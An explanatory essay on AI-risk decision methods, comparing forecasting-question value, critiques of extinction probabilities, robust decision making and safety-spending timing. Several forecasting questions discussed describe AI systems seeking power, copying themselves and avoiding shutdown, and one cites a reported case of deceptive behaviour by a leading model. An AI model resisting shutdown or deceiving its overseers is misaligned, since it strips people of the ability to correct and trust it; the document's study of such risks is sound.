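The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25%, and the specialists' was 16.8%. The table shows how much information each group expected from some of the questions, as an average percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds poorly | 6.34% | not asked |
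| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups could eventually make an extinction-level pathogen | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
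| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

(Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

These rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave the 2030 question about shutting people out a score of 25%, and without that answer the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. They gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The answer is worth only 0.003 bits, a fifth as much as the question in the earlier example. The percentage looks large because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty to begin with.

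McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because, in a small sample, one unusual person may represent a real faction. That is reasonable, but the same person had scored the question at 1.8% in the quick round two months earlier. Across all the superforecasters, quick and careful scores for the 2030 questions correlated at just 0.03. The question about deep-learning revenue scored zero in every quick answer, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. The specialists' stand-ins did no better. A question about AI making purchases, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the specialists' 2030 questions. Some of the discarded questions may therefore have been better than those kept.

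The comparison with popular questions is firmer. Superforecasters expected nine times as much information from the interview questions resolving by 2030 as from the platform questions (p = .025). Without the one extreme answer, the advantage would still be roughly sixfold. The platform questions that scored close to zero included whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI would generate a full-length film. The comparison was not quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because people on those sites choose questions that interest them rather than looking for indicators of extinction. For questions resolving later, the advantage was elevenfold but not statistically significant (p = .10).

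The specialists expected the later questions to be far more useful, at an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions (p = .043). A government that wants to know whether the specialists are right may have to wait decades for the most useful answers.

Several answers together could change people's forecasts more than a single answer would. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions, and their responses implied an average extinction estimate of 0.94%. That estimate would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey, before any of the four questions had resolved. Thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds, though something outside the exercise could also have done so.

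The method also takes a lot of resources, and AI might be able to write questions with fewer. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that people at a small event in 2023 found indicator questions written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than those written by humans. They judged the questions without knowing whether a human or the model had written them.

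### Looking for answers that would bring people together

Two people can both learn from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) therefore uses a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce their disagreement.

They measure disagreement by what each person would gain, in expected logarithmic score, from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts p and q, the two gains add up to:

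Disagreement = (p − q) × ln(odds of p / odds of q)

Value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(yes) × disagreement if yes + P(no) × disagreement if no]

The two people may also disagree about P(yes), so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A negative result means that learning the answer should increase their disagreement.

In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Knowing the answer to that one question would therefore remove 99% of their disagreement.

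Real disagreements were much harder to reduce. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 AI risk sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. The participants read, argued and proposed questions that might divide them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

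The best question found was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group expected to learn most by 2030 from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds and whether major powers went to war. The sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but it does not help anyone work out what evidence to look for. The median member of either group would learn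 nothing about the risk from faster US economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to have a single question that would settle much of their disagreement, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception because they disagree only about one event in the near future. The two groups in the study differed more about the distant future, and questions about 2030 can do little to settle that difference. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

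People may also divide the subject differently. Someone who thinks mainly about whether institutions are competent may see two questions about government as almost the same, while someone else sees them as separate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends that people forecast on each other's trees to see whether they disagree about probabilities or about which events matter.

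### What an answer means when it arrives

Some of the 2030 indicators may already have occurred. One question in the conditional trees study was whether an AI system would behave deceptively. Superforecasters gave this a 32% chance and said that, on average, a "yes" would roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk. Specialists gave it a 66% chance, and a "yes" would barely have changed their estimates. The question can resolve "yes" if a top AI company publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its own leading models. OpenAI reported such behaviour in its o1 model in 2024, so on a literal reading the answer is already "yes". A finding in a company's test report seems unlikely to triple many people's estimates, so the forecasters may have had something more alarming in mind.

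Participants in the 2023 project also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave 10%. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which at least comes close to what the question described. But by their own answers, the median member of each group should learn little or nothing about catastrophe from this.

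The question about AI shutting people out of money, voting or travel could also get a "yes" because of ordinary fraud checks. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime. That number is already more than 1% of the British population, although one person can have several accounts and many of the freezes may have lasted less than the required year. If banks handed these decisions to AI, the freezes alone might come close to meeting the condition. The revenue question, by contrast, cannot get a "yes" before 2030, because revenue has to keep doubling until then.

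Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people's expectations can affect how they read a question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture an AI resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that only just meets the wording. They may then update differently because they imagined different events. A question writer could reduce this problem by asking separately about mild and severe versions of the event.

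Readers can also mistake a change in a forecast for an effect of the event that prompted it. The specialists said that AI shutting people out on a large scale would, on average, nearly double their estimates of the probability of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might make the world safer by prompting governments to act. Both could be true, because the event might reduce the risk and still be evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took into account everything an event would reveal. A forecaster who thinks AI regulations are helpful may still become more worried when a government passes them, believing that only a frightening development would have led to them. Policymakers therefore can't use these numbers to estimate what a policy would do.

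It is also unclear how well people can make such forecasts. Many of the superforecasters at first gave contradictory answers, such as a higher probability for the indicator and extinction together than for extinction alone. From 2030, researchers can ask the participants for new estimates and check whether their minds changed as much as they had predicted.

### Information is not the same as value

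Even if all the forecasts were reliable, the measure would not show which questions are worth asking, because it leaves out what anyone would do with the answer. The table illustrates this with the regulator's safeguard. It adds the information measure to the values calculated earlier for the two tests of whether a model is dangerous.

| Source | Information (bits) | Percentage of maximum | Value if the safeguard costs 2 | Value if the safeguard costs 20 |
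|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 0.056 | 29% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Narrow test | 0.065 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Perfect information | 0.194 | 100% | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The broad test removes 29% of the regulator's uncertainty whatever the safeguard costs, but it is worth nothing if the safeguard costs 20. The narrow test removes more uncertainty but is worth less than the broad test if the safeguard costs 2.

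By these standards, a question that removes 5% of someone's uncertainty about extinction is very informative. Whether it would help them decide anything depends on how close their estimate is to the decision threshold.

### Adding payoffs to the method

The surveys already collect most of what the calculation needs: each person's current probability, the chance of a "yes" and the new probability if it happens. The decision maker has to add the options, their costs and the loss that each would avert. For a choice between acting and not acting, the value of a question is:

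Value = chance of the answer that changes the choice × distance from the new probability to the threshold × loss that acting would avert

If neither answer changes the choice, the value is zero. For the broad test and the cheap safeguard, the value is 12.1% × (19.8% − 4%) × 50, or 0.96, as before.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, and the kind of question that each finds most informative. The sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance, which a "yes" to their question would raise to 3.37%. The concerned participant gives it a 25% chance, which a "yes" to theirs would lower to 6.2%. Each question has a 20% chance of a "yes". The sceptic's question provides about 9% of the maximum information and the concerned participant's about 5%. The table shows what each question is worth if acting would avert a loss of 1,000.

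| Decision threshold | Value of the sceptic's question | Value of the concerned participant's question |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, the answer would not change either person's decision, because whatever it was, the concerned participant would act and the sceptic would not. At 20%, the concerned participant's question is worth far more than the sceptic's at any threshold in the table, although it scores lower on the percentage measure. The superforecaster whose single answer scored 25% of the maximum would get a value of only 0.4 at a threshold of 2%, because they thought the event very unlikely.

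Payoffs can also change which questions are good at resolving disagreements. If METR found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's risk forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%, so the gap would hardly shrink. But both would now support a precaution that is worth taking when the risk is above 0.5%, though they would still disagree about one with a threshold of 5%. An organiser who wants agreement on a policy should therefore look for questions that would lead people to the same choice, even if their probabilities remain far apart.

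An answer that arrives in 2030 cannot help with a grant that a foundation must approve this year, unless the foundation can cancel or expand the grant later. When calculating a question's value, the decision maker should include only the options that will still be open when the answer arrives, then subtract the expected loss from waiting. A question with a value of 2.7 is not worth waiting for if the expected loss from the delay is 5.

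The simplest change would be for interviewers to ask people what would raise their estimate, and then what they would want a government or company to do differently if that happened. If the answer is "nothing", the forecasting question may still help explain why people disagree, but it should not take up much of a decision maker's time. Researchers could then repeat the value calculation for each person's forecasts over a range of thresholds. A question that would change the choice for many people, at thresholds the decision maker finds plausible, is a better candidate than one whose high average score depends on a single answer.

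## Comparing plans when no probability can be trusted

Calculating the value of a forecasting question requires a probability of catastrophe, and some critics say nobody has a usable one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. If they are right, a regulator needs a way to compare plans that does not start from a probability. One such method, robust decision making, tests plans against many possible futures to find plans that do acceptably in most of them.

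### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers do it by counting past accidents. Their estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Forecasters of extinction caused by AI have no similar events to count. They have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but they can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

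A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

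That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely between people. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say the estimates of those two groups differ by a factor of at least 100.

They also argue that track records cannot expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 1,000 questions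 about events with true probabilities below 1% would be enough under either score, which is still far more than the tournament's 38 resolved questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They believe that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, they argue, the people who lose out deserve a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. They do not object to private organisations using such forecasts, and they welcome forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the economy. They recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

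### Doing nothing also implies a view of the odds

A reader commenting under the essay asks how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The reader agrees that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high.

The objection applies to any decision about a risk. A regulator who refuses to state a probability and then leaves out the safeguard from the earlier example is acting as if the probability were below the 4% threshold, and leaving that assumption unstated only makes it harder to challenge.

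Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, while people who oppose restrictions don't have the same duty. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the burden of proof on the other side. In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. Both principles are reasonable, but they address who should bear the consequences if the regulator makes a mistake, and neither helps estimate which mistake is more likely.

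Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is also stricter than it sounds. Fire insurance would fail this test, because it is a waste of money for someone whose house cannot burn down. An AI policy can pass only if it has some other benefit, such as reducing ordinary fraud. Such policies are worth finding, but a regulator who considers only them will reject every policy whose sole benefit is protection against catastrophe.

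### How robust decision making works

Researchers at RAND have developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, define deep uncertainty as a situation where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions to consequences. People making decisions about AI risk face both problems, and they may also disagree about which values to use.

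Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best plan for it. If people dispute the prediction, they can end up arguing about it instead of about the plan. If they trust it too much, they may choose a plan that fails when something else happens. Robust decision making runs the analysis backwards, starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail:

1. Frame the choice. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
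2. Generate many futures. A computer model calculates how each plan would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Compute each plan's regret in each future (how far it falls short of the best plan there). Analysts can also check whether the plan meets a fixed target.
4. Find the conditions under which a plan fails. Statistical software looks for a simple combination of assumptions that separates the failures from the successes.
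5. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

The model has to be roughly right about what would follow from each set of assumptions, but it doesn't have to predict which future will happen.

Robert Lempert, one of the method's main developers, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can undermine both the decision and public trust. His remedy includes using several models and involving the people affected. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he uses the method to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, aiming to manage uncertainty through the choice of action without relying on scientists to remove it first.

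### A water plan tested against 200 futures

Lempert and colleagues describe a completed case from Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler, made a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

The researchers built a computer model and used it to test the plan in 200 possible futures, which differed in climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

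Of the six uncertain factors that the researchers varied, only one combination of three caused the high costs:

- rainfall fell by at least 10%
- the share of rain soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%
- climate change reduced imports of water more than expected.

All three had to happen together. Otherwise the plan should do fairly well.

The researchers then tried a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose that version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut failures to 25. Making every improvement on the list immediately would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been the hardest plan to carry out.

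Most of the gain therefore came from a commitment to check and respond, which didn't require anyone to agree on a climate forecast. According to RAND, even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. It is less clear how much the method helped the agency, because the results come from the researchers' own model rather than a comparison with other agencies.

### Four futures for AI policy

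A small table can show how the comparison might work for AI. Suppose a regulator can wait, introduce light safeguards that tighten automatically when a trigger is met (such as a test that finds a dangerous ability), or require a strict licence for every advanced model. AI progress may be slow and safe, fast and safe, dangerous with a warning that sets off the trigger, or dangerous without one.

The losses below are invented and include both the cost of the policy and any damage from AI. The regret is in brackets.

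| Plan | Slow and safe | Fast and safe | Dangerous with warning | Dangerous without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 60 (45) | 100 (60) |
| Safeguards with a trigger | 3 (3) | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 70 (30) |
| Strict licensing | 15 (15) | 25 (25) | 20 (5) | 40 (0) |

No plan is best in every future, so the regulator needs a rule for choosing. Four common ones give these results:

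| Rule | What the regulator compares | Waiting | Trigger | Licensing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Largest loss | 100 | 70 | 40 | Licensing |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 60 | 30 | 25 | Licensing |
| Equal odds | Average loss | 40 | 23.25 | 25 | Trigger |
| Satisficing | Number of futures with a loss of 20 or less | 2 | 3 | 2 | Trigger |

Maximin gets its name from maximising the minimum payoff, which here means making the largest loss as small as possible. It is extremely cautious because it compares plans only by their worst outcomes. The regulator would still choose licensing if it cost 39 in each of the other three futures.

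Minimax regret also compares plans by their worst case, but it includes losses from unnecessary caution. Licensing has a maximum regret of 25, reached if AI is fast and safe, because waiting would have caused no loss. The trigger plan has a maximum regret of 30, reached if the danger comes without warning, so licensing is slightly better by this rule.

Satisficing means choosing the plan whose results are good enough in the most futures, and the choice depends heavily on the limit the regulator sets for an acceptable loss. The trigger plan is acceptable in the most futures if the limit is 20, waiting if it is 4, and licensing if it is 40. A regulator could get any of the three plans by adjusting the limit, so it should set the limit before seeing the table. The water agency's budget gave it a natural limit, but an acceptable loss from AI is much harder to define.

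### How a bad option can change the choice

Minimax regret is odd in that an option the regulator would reject can still change the regrets of the other plans. Suppose someone proposes subsidising the deployment of AI, with losses of −5, −10, 80 and 100 in the four futures (a negative loss is a gain). The regulator would reject this option under all four rules. But it has the lowest loss in the two safe futures, and regret is measured from the lowest loss in each future, so the other plans' regrets rise in those two.

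| Plan | Largest regret without the subsidy option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards with a trigger | 30 | 30 |
| Strict licensing | 25 | 35 |
| Subsidised deployment | – | 65 |

The regret of licensing is now 35 if AI is fast and safe, because the subsidy would have gained 10 and licensing would have lost 25. The trigger plan has the smallest maximum regret, so the regulator switches to it, even though nothing has changed about AI or what either plan would do.

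This is somewhat reasonable, because if subsidies really could have brought a gain of 10, choosing licensing meant giving up more than the first table showed. But a lobbyist could also defeat licensing by proposing an option that nobody will choose. A regulator that uses minimax regret should settle the list of options in advance and check whether removing any rejected option would change the result. The other three rules don't have this problem, because they use only each plan's own losses.

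### Revising the plan

Much of the point of robust decision making is to find out why a plan fails and improve it, rather than just choose among the original plans. The trigger plan does badly only when danger comes without warning, which could happen if AI progress suddenly accelerated. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord warns that five years of progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise have led to regulation.

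Suppose the regulator adds inspections of AI companies from the start. The inspections add 2 to the plan's loss in every future, but in the future without warning they prevent 15 in damage. The revised plan's losses are 5, 7, 17 and 57. Its largest regret is 17, compared with 25 for licensing, and its average loss is 21.5, the lowest of any plan. Its loss is still 20 or less in three futures. The regulator would now choose licensing only under maximin.

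Given the losses in the table, the revised plan beats licensing on minimax regret only if its loss in the future without warning is below 65. Since inspections cost 2, they must prevent more than 7 in damage. An engineer or a former inspector may be able to help judge whether inspections would do that, even if they have no idea how likely human extinction is.

### What the regulator would have to believe

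Lempert and colleagues suggest asking which assumptions would justify rejecting one option in favour of another. Probability then returns, at the end of the analysis instead of the beginning. For the original trigger plan and licensing, the differences between their losses give the answer. Licensing has the lower expected loss if:

30 × P(dangerous without warning) > 12 × P(slow and safe) + 20 × P(fast and safe) + 5 × P(dangerous with warning)

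If the other three futures are equally likely, this is true once the chance of danger without warning exceeds about 29%. The threshold is 40% if the only alternative is that AI is fast and safe, and 14% if the only alternative is danger with a warning.

The same method shows when waiting is better than the trigger plan. Waiting reduces the loss by 3 or 5 if AI is safe, but increases it by 45 or 30 if AI is dangerous. If the total chance of danger is below about 6%, waiting has the lower expected loss however the rest of the probability is divided. Above about 14%, the trigger plan does. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely a warning is and how fast safe progress would be.

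The trigger plan does fairly well in most of the futures, but it is not the best choice for everyone. Someone who gives danger a 1% chance, split equally between the two dangerous futures, and splits the other 99% equally among the remaining futures expects to lose 0.8 by waiting and 4.4 with the trigger plan, so waiting is better for them. But the regulator no longer needs a precise estimate. Two advisers who put the total chance of danger at 20% and 30% can agree to reject waiting, and two who put it at 0.1% and 3% can agree to wait.

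Sometimes nearly all plausible assumptions favour the same option. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress debated whether to renew this guarantee and wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would decide to pay.

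The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed that conclusion. RAND started from a commercial firm's estimates of the chance of a large attack, but showed how the answer would change if those estimates were too high or too low. Congress renewed the guarantee. The analysis was persuasive because people could disagree widely about the risk of terrorism and what Congress would pay, yet still support the same policy. In the invented AI table, the best policy depends on which plausible view someone holds, since a sceptic should wait and a pessimist should license.

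### Choosing the futures also means choosing the odds

Critics of scenario methods say that analysts put probabilities back in when they choose which futures to include. This happens in the four-futures table, where two of the four futures are dangerous, so averaging the losses assumes a 50% chance of danger. Few sceptics would accept that figure if the regulator stated it openly.

How the regulator divides up the possible futures can also change which plan has the lowest average loss. Suppose the regulator splits danger without warning into accidents and deliberate misuse, with the same losses for each. With equal odds for each future, the average loss is now 32.6 for the trigger plan and 28 for licensing, so licensing is the better choice instead. A sceptic could reply by listing ten versions of each safe future. Waiting would then have the lowest average loss, because the two dangerous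 futures would make up only 9% of the list.

Duplicates do not affect maximin or minimax regret, because repeating a future doesn't change the worst result. But both rules are very sensitive to which futures are on the list. If the regulator omits the "danger without warning" future, the trigger plan wins under all four rules. Omitting that future treats it as impossible, while including it gives it as much influence as a nearly certain one. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include therefore requires at least a rough judgement about probability.

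Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased, which is one reason for using hundreds. More futures help analysts find combinations that nobody had thought of, but they do not remove the problem. If the California researchers had considered a wider range of droughts, the original plan might have failed in 150 futures instead of 120, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

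The conditions under which the plan fails are more trustworthy than the number of futures in which it fails, because that number depends on how many dry futures the researchers include. The plan fails when the same three things happen together, regardless of how many dry futures are included. People can discuss how likely that combination is, and the agency can watch for it.

### Two kinds of regret

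In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord criticises people who choose projects to avoid regret. For example, someone might refuse to write a book about AI because AI could transform the world before anyone reads it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, with a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world in that time. The author might feel "like a chump", but the book would keep 80% of its expected value. Ord thinks people should compare projects by expected value and ignore that feeling.

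The criticism is right about the feeling of regret but only partly right about minimax regret. Suppose a short project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, and a long one is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The largest regret is 1 for the long project, if AI arrives early, and 9 for the short one, if AI arrives late. Minimax regret therefore favours the long project, as Ord would. The people Ord has in mind worry about wasted effort and forget that they might also regret a missed opportunity, whereas minimax regret counts both.

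The rule and Ord's advice can still conflict. If the long project is worth only 1.5 when AI arrives late, its largest regret is still 1, but the short project's falls to 0.5, so minimax regret now favours the short project. With a 1 in 5 chance of early AI, however, the long project has the higher expected value, at 1.2 against 1, and it stays ahead as long as that chance is below one third. Someone who is confident that the chance is below one third would ignore useful information by following minimax regret.

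Ord gives an 80% chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, and treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare for several dates. For example, if some experts think a volcano could erupt within a year and others say ten years or more, the nearby town needs an evacuation plan now and should start building earthworks to divert the lava. Ord uses rough probabilities to reach this advice, which is close to what a robust analysis would recommend.

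A regulator can combine the approaches. If it trusts a range of probabilities, it should calculate each plan's expected losses across that range and look for a plan that does well throughout. It should use minimax regret or maximin only if it cannot narrow the range enough to choose, and then say openly that it is accepting extra losses to avoid the worst results.

### The method's use in AI policy

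Several recent papers recommend this kind of planning for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities they would need in each. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency already has such a national list for other emergencies. Governments could not afford everything on the AI list, so the paper suggests giving priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures and to low-cost protection against the most severe ones. It names robust decision making as one way to choose, and recommends that governments revisit the choice whenever conditions pass signposts agreed in advance. Otherwise, according to the paper, they may simply react to whichever risk is in the news.

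Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to build scenarios, rather than plan around a single date. They suggest triggers for revising those scenarios. For example, planners who assume advanced AI is far off should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also argues that public policy should not depend on one forecast of progress up to 2030, and proposes a framework of risk tiers, conditional controls and regular revision.

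These are recommendations and frameworks. No published study seems to have applied the whole method to an AI policy, which would mean using a computer model to test the policy in hundreds of futures, searching for the conditions under which it fails and revising the plan. Most completed applications are in fields such as water, energy and flood protection. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for instance, cites a 2025 study that used the method to evaluate state support for nuclear power in Britain.

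The main obstacle is probably building the model. The California researchers knew roughly how rainfall affects an aquifer, but nobody knows nearly as much about how far licensing would slow a dangerous project, or whether it would drive developers abroad. An analyst could guess at those relationships and run the model 10,000 times, but the results would be only as good as the guesses. The number of runs might even make the guesses seem more reliable than they are, which is the criticism Narayanan and Kapoor make of extinction probabilities.

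Another difficulty is that an AI regulator might have only months to respond to a signpost, whereas the water agency could check its supplies every five years because shortages develop slowly. Companies could also keep the relevant information secret until it was too late. Any serious application to AI would therefore have to include futures in which the signposts fail to give enough warning.

Emergency planning looks like the best place for a first attempt. Officials know roughly what backup communications or extra hospital capacity would cost, and they can use data from earlier disasters to check a model of how much these would help.

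## Setting safety research priorities under uncertain timelines

People who fund or carry out AI safety research often choose between work that would help soon and work that would help later. For example, a funder could pay to improve the tests that companies run on next year's models or to train doctoral students who will start contributing in the 2030s. The better choice depends partly on AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Experts' timelines differ by decades, and in November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved theirs sharply earlier. The choice also depends on how much good each kind of work would do, which is at least as uncertain as the timelines.

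### Weighing odds against leverage

Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, gives a short rule for comparing two kinds of work that each help in a different scenario:

Ratio of value = odds ratio × leverage ratio

The odds ratio is how likely the first scenario is relative to the second. The leverage ratio is how much good a unit of work does in the scenario it targets, relative to a unit of the other kind of work in the other scenario.

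Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole of civilisation, comes within five years. The odds are then 1 to 4, so work that is useful only if AI comes that early must do over four times as much good in that case as work aimed at later AI does otherwise. The threshold is lower for work that keeps some value either way. If a project aimed at early AI also trains researchers who can move to other problems, and so does half as much good as the work aimed at later AI when AI comes late, the threshold falls from four times to twice.

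The odds come from forecasters, but someone also has to estimate the leverage. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) tried to do so for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") and AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The first of its two models assumes that the chance of solving a safety problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling helps about equally. An extra researcher then matters less on a problem that thousands of people will eventually study:

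Value of soon work / value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × (total resources for later / total resources for soon)

The relevance ratio accounts for people having a better idea of what will help if AI comes soon. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the factors. Multiplied together, these imply that work on the scenario where AI comes soon is 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario much less likely.

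The second model assumes that work done today attracts more people, who attract more people in turn. This extra growth offsets diminishing returns, so the ratio of work already done on each problem replaces the last two factors. The median guess for that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. The guesses varied widely. Multiplying the lowest guesses for the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

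### Turning timelines into a spending schedule

A funder has to decide how fast to spend as well as what to spend on. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The model works as follows:

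1. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, with diminishing returns. The stocks can lose value as technology changes, and influence costs more as competitors arrive.
2. The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is.
3. The chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
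4. The model multiplies that chance by the probability that AGI arrives in a given year, and adds up the results for all years:

Utility = ∫ P(AGI arrives at t) × P(success if it arrives at t) × discount factor(t) dt

A program then searches for the spending schedule with the highest utility. Money spent now helps if AGI arrives soon, while invested money grows and can buy more if AGI arrives late. Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and at 8.5% after ten years, and used a 2% discount rate to allow for other catastrophes. In their middle case for the difficulty of making AGI safe, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year this decade if the median arrival date is 2030, and about 12% if it is 2040. They estimate that actual spending is no more than 3%.

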